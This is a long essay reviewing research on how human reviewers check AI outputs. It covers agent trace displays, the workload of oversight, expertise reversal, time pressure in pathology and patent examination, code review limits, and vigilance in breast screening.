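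Nine of the 12 complained that the trace was wordy, repetitive or hard to make sense of. One found it hard to go back after failing to check something at the time. Sweller and colleagues describe a similar problem for students, who have to hold information in mind when it disappears after a few seconds, as in speech or video. Information in a live view of an agent's browser disappears in the same way, so screenshots that a reviewer can return to should help.

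For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. A *flowchart* showed the agent's steps as boxes and arrows. A *citation* display gave the answer in prose and linked its claims to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one completed, and the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes wouldn't bring guests. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

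| Display | Correct judgements on wrong answers | Correct judgements on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The differences are less reliable than they look. The percentages for wrong answers come from about 23 judgements per display, so the specification's advantage over the flowchart was six judgements. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

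Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps seemed logical or that they would have done the same. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price halfway through. The flowchart showed the plan clearly but made this kind of error easy to miss. Participants took longest with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display. Some found the specification confusing because it separated the requirements from the account of what the agent did, so part of the extra time may have been wasted, but part of it was spent checking.

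A teacher can cut unnecessary detail from a lesson because they know the subject and which details the student can do without. The designer of a review screen can't do this as safely, because they don't know which detail of the next output will be wrong. A summary that leaves out 90% of a trace may also leave out the error.

The third study tested a new interface based mainly on the specification. Participants found errors faster (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, a difference in standard deviations corrected for small samples), but their accuracy barely improved (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed errors with the old display (*g* = 0.85). With 12 participants, the study could easily have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Still, an organisation that tracked only review times and reviewers' confidence would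 have judged the interface a clear success.

The agent in the second study ran on GPT-4o, and current agents would make fewer of these mistakes. The finding about reviewers probably still applies, because better agents also give more convincing accounts of what they did. The participants were reviewing everyday tasks, such as looking up ticket prices, where they knew roughly what a good answer looked like. A specialist checking a legal argument might examine each step more closely.

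### Overseeing AI as a job

A well-designed screen doesn't help much if the reviewer has stopped caring. Two studies looked at how oversight feels to the people who do it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and check there, focus on borderline cases, or choose tests that were easy and pleasant to grade. Choosing easy and pleasant tests makes the work nicer, but the sample is no more likely to include the AI's worst errors.

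The participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers and the AI. The researchers combined these wishes with the SMART model of good work, in which work should be stimulating, build mastery, allow autonomy, connect people and make tolerable demands.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed a real oversight job for three months, in which eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, alongside teaching and grading.

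The tutors found the workload mostly tolerable and felt fairly free in how they did the job. They complained that the work was repetitive, that it gave them little contact with students or each other, and that they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. Reducing the number of conversations would not have addressed these complaints.

In the last weeks the researchers changed the interface in six ways, with mixed results. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on and made the work more stimulating. A feature for sharing cases with colleagues gave them a sense of community, which they valued. But they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered, with good reason, since the project fed their feedback into the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues concluded that no interface could resolve this doubt unless the corrections actually affected the AI's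 behaviour.

Neither study counted the errors people caught, and eight tutors are too few for statistical tests. The studies also don't test whether reviewers check more carefully when they see the point of their work, though this is plausible. The tutors reviewed conversations after the students had read the answers, so they were under less pressure than reviewers who approve outputs before release.

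### Which effort is safe to save

*Overloaded minds and machines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in extending cognitive load theory to people who work with AI. Its authors include Fred Paas, who helped develop the theory. They compare overloaded working memory with the failures of AI systems whose tasks exceed their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. They propose a model, "bounded agent complementarity", in which load shifts between person and machine as conditions change, and leave its predictions for others to test.

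When this proposal is applied to review, the machine that would relieve the reviewer may be the one whose work the reviewer is checking, or one with similar blind spots. If g-AMIE summarised its own note for a busy physician, the summary would also leave out the missing hospital care. Faas and colleagues cite a related point by Baum and Laux, that an overseer needs judgement at least partly independent of the system, and that this independence erodes when the overseer sees the case through the system's own account.

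Wang and colleagues also list metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, among the things that set people apart from AI systems. But participants in the third agent study grew more confident in answers that were wrong, which gives organisations a reason to doubt that reviewers will notice when they haven't looked closely enough.

The safest way to save reviewers effort is to make the evidence easier to reach. A link to the patient's exact words, a screenshot that stays available, or two documents side by side all leave the judgement to the reviewer. These aids help only if reviewers read the evidence. In the second agent study, some participants took the presence of supporting evidence as a reason to believe the answer, and some didn't open all the screenshots.

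Saving reviewers effort is much riskier when the display replaces their own checking. A tidy account of the agent's steps can do this, and so can a tick beside a requirement. In the second agent study, the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as complete, even if the agent hadn't completed it. A reviewer who relied on the tick would finish sooner and pass the error. The list of assumptions was more useful because it gave participants something extra to think about. Participants praised it, and some used it to find errors.

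An organisation can therefore test a new layout by counting the errors that reviewers catch with and without it, and treat a faster review as an improvement only if reviewers still catch as many errors. For the clinical note, the most useful change might slow the physician down. The screen could ask the physician where the patient should be treated before it shows the AI's plan.

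## How reviewing differs from learning when the reviewer is an expert

A screen that requires a physician to choose where to treat a patient before seeing the AI's plan deliberately makes the review harder. Teachers also make work harder when they test students on a chapter instead of letting them reread it, but they do so to help students remember the material later, whereas the hospital needs the right decision about the current patient. Cognitive load theory was developed for teaching, so some of its advice changes when an expert is making a decision.

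| | Learner | Expert reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Knowledge that lasts | A correct decision now |
| Difficulty | Can strengthen memory | Costs time, and pays only if it exposes errors |
| Guidance | Supplies missing knowledge | May repeat what the reviewer knows |
| Main source of effort | Making sense of new material | Holding one's own solution beside the AI's and finding hidden assumptions |
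| Success | Remembering or using the knowledge later | Catching errors and passing sound outputs |

### When difficulty is worth it

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes learning, which shows up in long-term retention or new situations, from performance, which a teacher can observe during practice. AI tools can raise one while lowering the other. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026), 55 computer science students did three short programming tasks. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could only search the web. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the tasks and the search group 69%.

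The students then answered ten questions about the work without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%, and two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Because the gap hardly changed, the ChatGPT group probably learned less to begin with rather than forgetting faster, perhaps because they spent about 16 minutes on the tasks and the search group spent 24.

A teacher would call this a bad result for ChatGPT, but it would be a good one for an employer who only needed working code. Reviewers are mostly in the employer's position. A lawyer who forgets a contract an hour after approving it has done nothing wrong if the approval was right. The experiment is weak evidence of how well people check, though, because it didn't measure whether students spotted mistakes in ChatGPT's code.

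The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term *desirable difficulties* for obstacles that slow practice but improve memory. *Introducing desirable difficulties into practice and instruction* (Bjork and Bjork, 2023) lists four: varying the conditions of practice, mixing topics, spacing out study sessions, and using tests instead of rereading. Most of them do little to improve a verdict that is due the same day. Mixing contracts, invoices and privacy notices in one queue might teach a trainee to tell different kinds of error apart, but an expert mainly loses time finding their place again after each switch.

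Testing is the exception, but it helps reviewers for a different reason than it helps learners. A physician who commits to an answer first may remember the case better, but the review benefits because the physician forms a view before the AI's plan can influence it. An organisation that wants to slow its reviewers down should therefore be able to name the errors that the extra effort will expose.

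### When guidance gets in the way

Expertise reversal is the finding that guidance that helps novices can hinder people who already know the subject. Three early experiments compared ways of combining a technical diagram with text. Less expert learners did best when the text was part of the diagram, so that they didn't have to look back and forth. As learners gained expertise, they came to do best with the diagram alone. They learned nothing new from the text, but still had to read it and match it to the diagram. When processing unneeded information hinders people in this way, it is called the *redundancy effect*.

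Slava Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a study in which people read extracts from Shakespeare, either alone or with a modern translation and explanatory notes beside each line. Novices did better with the notes. Shakespeare experts did better without them and reported a heavier mental load with them, because they couldn't help checking the notes against their own interpretations.

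Kalyuga notes that "expertise" here usually means narrow knowledge of one kind of task, well short of professional mastery, and that experts generally still outperform novices with either design. Only the ranking of the designs reverses, and sometimes even that stays the same. In one psychology course, prompts helped students write learning journals early in the semester. Later, the prompts made no difference to what students learned, although students who received them put in less effort.

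The Shakespeare result doesn't always apply to reviewers. Checking the notes distracted the experts from the play, but checking is a reviewer's job. If an AI system drafts a contract clause and adds 400 words explaining the wording, the redundancy effect applies to the explanation only if nobody else will rely on it. If the explanation goes to the client as advice, it is part of the output and the lawyer has to check it too.

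Expertise reversal predicts that long explanations that are only there to help the reviewer will slow experts down without making them more accurate, and may make them less accurate by drawing attention away from the output. Novices should benefit, provided the explanation doesn't overload them. But cognitive load theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Experts' knowledge frees up working memory, so they should cope better than novices with clutter of any kind. The theory doesn't settle which effect is larger. The answer may depend on whether experts can ignore the explanation, which the Shakespeare experts couldn't.

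### Tests of the prediction

Nobody appears to have compared experts and novices reviewing the same long AI outputs with and without explanations. The closest experiment, reported in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), had 30 players build a house in the video game Minecraft with an AI-controlled helper. The helper gave no explanation, a short phrase about what it was doing, or a decision tree showing how it chose its actions. The researchers then divided the players into 17 experts and 13 novices according to how fast each had built the house alone.

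Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the decision tree didn't help them. Experts took longer when they had explanations. Overall, players still rated the helper with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one that explained nothing, so asking reviewers whether they like an explanation may be a poor way to find out whether it helps. The results fit expertise reversal well, but the experiment timed people building something and didn't test whether they noticed the helper's mistakes. The researchers also divided players into experts and novices only after seeing the data.

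A later study of people working with an AI agent, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), provides weaker evidence in the same direction. Participants averaged 114 points with explanations and 125 without, but with only 38 people, the gap could be due to chance.

Other evidence suggests that experts are not simply at a disadvantage. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 finance professionals who used GPT-4o for a complex valuation. It estimated extraneous load from the transcripts, using signs such as how disjointed the conversation was. Among the less experienced professionals, a one-standard-deviation increase in this load was associated with a 0.61-standard-deviation drop in work quality. Among the more experienced, the drop was 0.22 and could have been due to chance. This pattern would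 fit with experts having spare mental capacity. However, the study didn't assign people to orderly or disjointed conversations, so people who were struggling may have produced the disjointed ones.

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do. It also cites research in which people new to AI gained less from explanations yet were more likely to feel satisfied with them. One way to reconcile this with the Minecraft result is that an explanation can serve as instruction or as evidence. An expert doesn't need instruction but may be the only person who can see that the stated reason for a decision is bad.

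The length of explanations probably matters as well. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people tried to learn a strategy. Short explanations by human experts helped those who started out stronger, while longer ones written by a language model were no better than learning alone, although other language models had rated them highly. The comparison between stronger and weaker learners was exploratory, but short explanations helped both Minecraft novices and strong learners, and elaborate ones helped neither. An organisation that doesn't know how expert its reviewers are would therefore be safest keeping explanations short and offering more detail on request.

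### Tutors who overrode the AI

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary review work. Its participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 non-tutors from an online panel. All learned the principles of effective praise, such as crediting a student's effort instead of saying "good job", and then judged whether examples of tutors' praise met the standard. In most rounds an AI system suggested an answer. The researchers made 16 of every 20 suggestions correct, and sometimes added written reasons, highlighted phrases or both.

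The suggestion can be treated as an output under review that a participant accepts or rejects. The table gives results for rounds in which participants saw a suggestion without an explanation. The *d′* values are calculated from the group averages.

| | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 34.0% | 24.5% |
| Right suggestions accepted | 79.4% | 86.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 70.3% | 74.2% |
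| *d′* | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that novices rely on AI too much and experts too little. The *d′* values suggest a narrower difference, in which tutors and non-tutors were about equally able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but tutors needed less evidence to reject a suggestion.

Whether the tutors or the non-tutors were better reviewers depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Out of 100 suggestions, 20 of them wrong, the tutors would catch about two more errors than the non-tutors but wrongly reject about six more sound suggestions, so the non-tutors would be more accurate overall. The tutors would still be the better reviewers if missing an error did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a sound suggestion, which is easy to imagine in medicine and harder to imagine for a judgement about praise.

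It is also doubtful that the tutors were experts in the relevant sense. They were 22 years old on average, and without AI suggestions they were right 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the non-tutors. The study may show what happens when people are more confident in their own judgement but no more skilled at the task.

Written reasons made participants more likely to accept the suggestion whether it was right or wrong, so they seem to have worked as persuasion. They also raised the tutors' average time per item from about 6 seconds to 10 without significantly improving accuracy. That matches the prediction for experts, but it was equally true of the non-tutors.

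### Where an expert's effort goes

*Augmenting Expert Cognition in the Age of Generative AI* (Siu and Fok, 2025) reports that professionals using an AI system to search business documents finished 16% sooner than those working without it, with no significant difference in accuracy. In the paper's interviews, researchers who write survey articles were glad to hand over tasks such as extracting data but wanted to do the interpretation themselves.

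Participants' checks depended on what the AI had produced. For a single fact, they could follow a link to the highlighted passage. For a synthesis of many documents, they ran several queries to see whether the answers agreed, and relied more on their own judgement. Siu and Fok warn that when an AI system draws a general conclusion, checking each source may not show whether the conclusion follows. The reviewer then needs an independent idea of a good answer. Neither study included novices for comparison, but *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) cites research on programming in which experts inspected data more deeply than novices did and checked the assumptions behind changes to it. It also notes that studies disagree about whether experience helps people get more out of language models. In some, experience makes no difference, and in at least one, AI made experts perform worse.

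Suppose an AI agent writes a 300-line change to an online shop's payment code so that it retries failed card payments. The code passes its automated tests, and the agent attaches a 600-word explanation. But if the bank takes the money and its reply gets lost, the new code treats the payment as failed and charges the customer again.

A senior engineer who has built payment systems opens the change expecting each payment to carry a unique reference, which lets the bank recognise a repeat. The engineer reads the 300 lines as a few familiar parts, such as the loop that tries again and the delay between attempts, finds no reference and rejects the change within ten minutes. Most of the effort went into comparing the agent's solution with the one the engineer had in mind. The explanation would have added 600 words to compare, most of them describing code the engineer could already read.

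The junior engineer doesn't have a solution in mind and reads the lines in order. The explanation helps by describing what each function does and why the delays get longer. After 40 minutes the junior engineer understands the code as written and approves it. Neither the code nor the explanation covers a lost reply, because the agent never considered one. The junior engineer has learned how to retry a payment, which would count as a good lesson, but has let through a change that will charge people twice.

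In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026), the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis explains why the junior engineer might not notice the problem. He argues that a programmer who misunderstands a system usually can't get a hand-written change to work, so writing the change checks their understanding. Someone approving a change that has already passed its tests doesn't get that check, and can believe they understand the code when they don't. Spinellis thinks junior programmers are more at risk, since people with less skill tend to overestimate themselves. He bases his argument on general findings in psychology, not on measurements of code review.

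The senior engineer's approach has a weakness too. If the agent had instead asked the bank whether the first payment went through before trying again, the engineer wouldn't have found the expected reference and might have rejected sound code, much as the tutors rejected sound suggestions. An unusual but correct solution can be harder for an expert to review than for a novice, who has no other solution in mind to set aside.

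The two engineers need different help. The senior engineer could see the code first and open the explanation only if something looks odd. The junior engineer could use a short explanation and a question such as "What happens if the bank received the first request?", which the senior engineer would ask without a reminder. Kalyuga reports that students did better when teachers gradually withdrew prompts as each student progressed than when the prompts stayed. The questions could likewise disappear as the junior engineer starts to catch these errors unaided. The finding comes from students writing journals, so applying it to code is an extrapolation.

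### Where reviewing and learning overlap

The contrast between learners and reviewers is useful for deciding what to put on a screen, but the same person can be an expert in one subject and not in another. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 people an AI system's readings of handwritten digits, with similar examples as explanations. Some digits were the numerals used in English, and others were those of Kannada, a language of southern India. People's response times and their judgments of how correct and helpful the system was differed sharply between the familiar and unfamiliar numerals. Similarly, a tax lawyer who is given a question about pensions may need an explanation that would get in the way on a tax question. Organisations that set the amount of guidance by job title will give the wrong amount whenever the subject changes.

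Reviewers also learn from the work. Someone who checks the same model's reports every day may discover, for example, that it cites real court cases but overstates what they decided, and will then know where to look. The 2026 study of people working with an AI agent offers faint evidence that explanations could speed up this learning. Participants who heard spoken explanations improved fastest, but the difference was well within what chance could produce, and their best scores were no higher than other participants'. This knowledge also goes out of date quickly, because a new version of the model may make different mistakes while the reviewer keeps looking for the old ones.

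Junior staff have long learned by checking other people's work. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) pooled 42 papers on learning from examples that contain mistakes. People learned slightly more from these than from correct examples or from solving problems themselves, by about a seventh of a standard deviation. The benefit was larger when learners had to explain the error or received an explanation of it, but an ordinary review queue often includes neither. The junior engineer who approved the double charge may hear about it weeks later from a customer complaint, or never. Having a senior colleague go through missed errors with juniors would slow both of them down, but the difficulty would be desirable because the juniors are learners as well as reviewers.

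It is less clear whether people can keep their skills by reviewing alone. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that practitioners increasingly supervise work they couldn't do themselves, and that AI may also remove the entry-level jobs where people used to acquire the judgement needed to supervise. They suggest rebuilding apprenticeships so that novices use AI under human mentors. Siu and Fok worry that handing over document search could keep people from developing the understanding they need to interpret the results.

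Both papers make arguments, but neither followed reviewers over time to see whether they got worse. The programming experiment measured beginners over two days. It suggests that people may learn less when AI does much of the work, which is different from experts losing what they already know. An expert's knowledge might last for decades, or go out of date quickly in a changing field.

If the skill does fade, experts will find it hard to notice. A senior engineer who hasn't written payment code for five years would still read the 300 lines fluently, but might no longer expect to see the unique reference, and would then approve the change as readily as the junior engineer did. Reviewers can guard against this by regularly doing some of the work without AI. An organisation has to count those hours as part of the reviewers' workload, even though they check no output during that time.

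## Time per item and length of session

An expert who can recognise a bad solution still needs enough time and attention to find it. Organisations often try to ensure both with round-number limits, such as 400 lines of code an hour or a break every half hour. There is fairly good evidence that people check less well when they have less time for each item. The evidence that they get worse during a session comes mostly from laboratories, and in the largest study of real work, people raised fewer false alarms the longer they continued.

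### Ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests fail when a sample contains too little tumour. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image.

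Without AI, the countdown raised the average absolute error of the estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI, the error rose only from 11.7 to 12.2 points, which could be due to chance. Hurried experts with AI were therefore more accurate than unhurried experts without it, although the system made substantial errors on about half of the images.

The researchers also measured how much weight participants gave the AI's advice:

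weight = |final − own| ÷ (|final − AI's| + |final − own|).

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight on the AI's suggestion is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. When the two estimates are 20 points apart, these averages correspond to moving 9.6 points towards the AI's estimate without the countdown and 10.8 points with it.

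Part of that small rise may come from inconsistency in the pathologists' estimates rather than reliance on the AI. They had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, and people rarely give exactly the same figure twice. The formula counts any change as a response to the AI, even one in the opposite direction, and hurried estimates are probably less consistent.

When the AI misled participants, their mistakes were larger with the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been on the correct side alone followed the AI to the wrong one. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the mistakes averaged 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Nineteen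 cases in each group are too few to be sure of the difference, but it is what one would expect if people correct the AI less when they have less time.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Across four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, each higher band gave the AI about 0.06 less weight, a difference as large as the effect of the countdown. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked its output.

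A countdown only roughly reproduces the time pressure of a busy day, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. Pathologists usually feel pressed because many cases are waiting, and they can decide which to hurry. A reviewer with 60 reports to approve by Friday can spend an hour on one and skim the rest, which may be better or worse than spending the same few minutes on each.

### Fewer hours per patent

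American patent examiners have worked under sustained time pressure for decades. An examiner reads an application, searches for earlier inventions and publications (the "prior art"), and either grants the patent or explains why not. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so the examiner must grant it unless they can give a reason for rejecting it, even if they ran out of time to find one.

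The Patent Office gives examiners less time per application as they move up the pay scale. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this rule to study 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at different pay grades, so the results don't simply reflect lenient examiners being promoted faster.

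| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | The same, separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 points | 10.8 points |

Patent examiners at the top grade had about half the time per application, and their grant rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher, depending on the method. The patent office granted 68% of applications overall. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that its grant rate would be about 14 percentage points lower if every examiner had the hours of a GS-7 examiner.

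The examiners cut back in ways that fit a shortage of time. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes the most work, because the examiner has to argue that a skilled person would have thought to combine several earlier documents. As hours fell, a smaller share of rejections rested on obviousness, and examiners, rather than applicants, found a smaller share of the prior art cited in granted patents. Owners were also less likely to renew the patents that higher-grade examiners had granted, which suggests that many of the extra patents were worth little.

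Promotion changes more than hours, though. Examiners at the top two steps can sign off some or all of their own work, and may try less hard when nobody checks it. Grants also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no such authority, but Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may have relaxed informally. They counter that the most time-consuming rejections fell most consistently, and that an examiner's grant rate jumped at promotion and later drifted down, by about 7 points after nine years at the top grade. Examiners learning to work with fewer hours would explain this pattern more naturally than supervisors suddenly relaxing and then slowly becoming stricter again.

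Reviewing a long AI-written report is more like examining a patent application than reading a medical image. The document is persuasive, some of its weaknesses are omissions, and the reviewer has to look elsewhere to find them. The study therefore gives good reason to expect that reviewers with too little time will still read the document but mainly cut the outside search. Someone who reads all of a market analysis but never opens its sources may feel thorough and miss every invented figure. The exact size of the effect won't carry over, since few reviewers of AI outputs have 20 hours for each one.

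### Where the advice on lines of code comes from

A common rule for software teams limits reviewers to 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. The numbers come from a study of Cisco that ended in May 2006, in which 50 developers did 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code in total. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the study from the point of view of Smart Bear, which sold the reviewing software and analysed the data.

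Smart Bear's study measured *defect density*, the number of defects reviewers found per 1,000 lines of code. Defect density dropped steeply when a review covered more than 200 lines or went faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Smart Bear concluded that reviewers were missing more defects in these reviews.

But defect density can fall because reviewers miss defects or because the code contains fewer of them. A 2,000-line change might be mostly routine code that is hard to get wrong, and reviewers may move quickly through code because it is simple. Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so the study could not separate these explanations.

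In the same article, reviewers found almost no defects when programmers had annotated their code before review. Smart Bear took this as a good sign, reasoning that the programmers had already found and fixed their own mistakes. The team checked this by reading 300 of these reviews, and saw reviewers arguing with the notes and thinking about other parts of the code. It reported no similar check for the large or fast reviews.

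The one-hour limit is supported by even less evidence. It comes from dividing a maximum of 400 lines per session by a maximum of 400 lines per hour. AgileConnection presents the result as a finding and adds that other research agrees, without describing that research. One-hour sessions may be sensible, but the Cisco data don't show that reviewers get worse in the second hour.

Reading 400 lines an hour is still a reasonable rule of thumb. At that speed, a reviewer would need 45 minutes for a 300-line change written by an AI agent, which is not excessive for code that handles payments. However, the rule came from developers reading code by colleagues, who could explain their choices and had usually struggled with the problem themselves.

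### Time spent checking an agent's code

Researchers have begun to measure the time people spend on AI-written code in which the location of the errors is already known. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent produced a "silent defect", a mistake that passed the automatic checks. Participants were told that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, and they had no time limit.

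Participants caught and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The link between time and success held after adjustment for repeated measurements and task order. Participants' confidence was little help in identifying failures, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures for which they gave a rating.

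Five extra minutes would not necessarily have saved the other tasks, because the 10.8 minutes include the time people spent repairing the defects they found. People may also spend longer on a task because something already looks suspicious. To measure the effect of time alone, researchers would have to give people 5, 10 or 20 minutes to review the same code and count the defects they catch. No such experiment on AI-written code seems to exist yet.

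Participants spent 62% of their time not typing in successful tasks, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones. When not typing, they were probably reading the code or thinking about unusual inputs, though the logs can't show this directly. A manager who judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes would therefore have mistaken some of the best checking for idleness.

People don't give every output the same attention. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry, bored or used to seeing the system succeed. Some described this as deliberate, while others noticed only afterwards that they had checked less, for example when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist. One said that when really busy, they might not realise they had stopped checking.

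*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports similar accounts from 17 experienced developers, gathered in July and August 2025. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would depend on someone understanding it. Others let the agent run freely on prototypes. The developers also had to review code again after each fix the agent made, since a fix could change other parts of the program.

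Many of the developers saved time by skimming, by checking the agent's plan instead of its code, or by treating passed tests as proof that the code was right. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, but the silent-defect experiment suggests that relying on passed tests can be risky. Every defect in that experiment passed the tests, and participants let about 60% of them through.

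Matching review time to the stakes makes sense if the reviewer can judge the stakes before reading. That is easy for a prototype nobody will use, but harder for a routine-looking change to a login page, because its importance may become clear only once the reviewer understands it. Teams could decide in advance which kinds of output need a full reading, so that a tired reviewer doesn't have to decide at the end of the day. Most interviewees in the developer study worked for one large technology company and gave agents fairly small tasks, so they may have had more time for each change than developers do now.

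### The half-hour rule

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied the problem by having Royal Air Force observers watch the hand of a specially made clock for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts for work that needs constant attention. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the *vigilance decrement*.

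Several professions then adopted limits on continuous work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) notes that British guidance for cervical screening laboratories calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes, and that European aviation rules require airport baggage screeners to take one every 20 to 30. According to the 2006 European guidelines for breast screening, readers' performance declined after 30 to 40 minutes. At 20 seconds per woman, 40 minutes is enough for 120 cases, which became the suggested maximum. Like the one-hour limit on code review, this maximum was calculated from other figures.

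Mackworth's task was also unlike most checking. The hand's jump lasted only a moment, so an observer who missed it could not look again. The observers also knew they were in an experiment and that nobody would die if they missed a signal. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 papers on the vigilance decrement in a medical database but found only four studies of people doing real work. One was the wartime radar report, which gave few details of its methods. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decrement, and the other two involved baggage screeners and Norwegian radiologists.

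### Reading mammograms backwards

In English breast screening, two experts independently read each woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35. Both used to read a batch in the same order, so if attention faded towards the end, both would be least attentive for the same women. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) proposed simply having one expert read the batch in reverse order.

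*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of whether two experts find more cancers when they read a batch of mammograms in opposite orders, so that any fading of attention affects different women. The trial included 360 experts and 1,194,147 women, and software randomly assigned batches to the same order or opposite orders. The experts found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. They also disagreed about equally often in both groups, although the theory predicted more disagreement with opposite orders.

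The trial was large enough to be convincing about short sessions. The team had hoped to detect 5 extra cancers per 10,000 women, and the upper end of the trial's margin of error was 4. But a typical batch takes about 20 minutes at the experts' median time of 36 seconds per case, or 40 minutes at their average of 69 seconds, and Mackworth's observers got worse only after half an hour. The trial could therefore have missed a decline that sets in later. Many experts read several batches in a row, so the researchers were able to return to the data and look at longer sessions.

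### Two hundred cases without a break

The 2024 analysis covered 1,069,566 women from the trial. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the time stamp on each decision to work out how many women an expert had assessed since their last break, which they defined as at least 20 minutes without a decision. They could also count missed cancers because they knew which women had developed symptoms within three years. Screening detected 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 appeared later.

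Over a session of 200 cases, the share of cancers that experts caught did not fall significantly, while they recalled fewer women for further tests. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of the session to 3.99% by the 40th case, 3.69% by the 100th and 3.24% by the 200th. The average time per case also fell, from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates equals 28,400 women called back unnecessarily each year.

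Nobody had assigned experts to long or short sessions, so other explanations need ruling out. One is that the women at the end of a list differed from those at the start, perhaps because a screening van saw older women in the morning. If that explained the fall in recalls, an expert reading the same list backwards would recall more and more women. The trial included pairs of experts who read the same list in opposite directions, with more than half a million women in each direction, and recalls fell in both.

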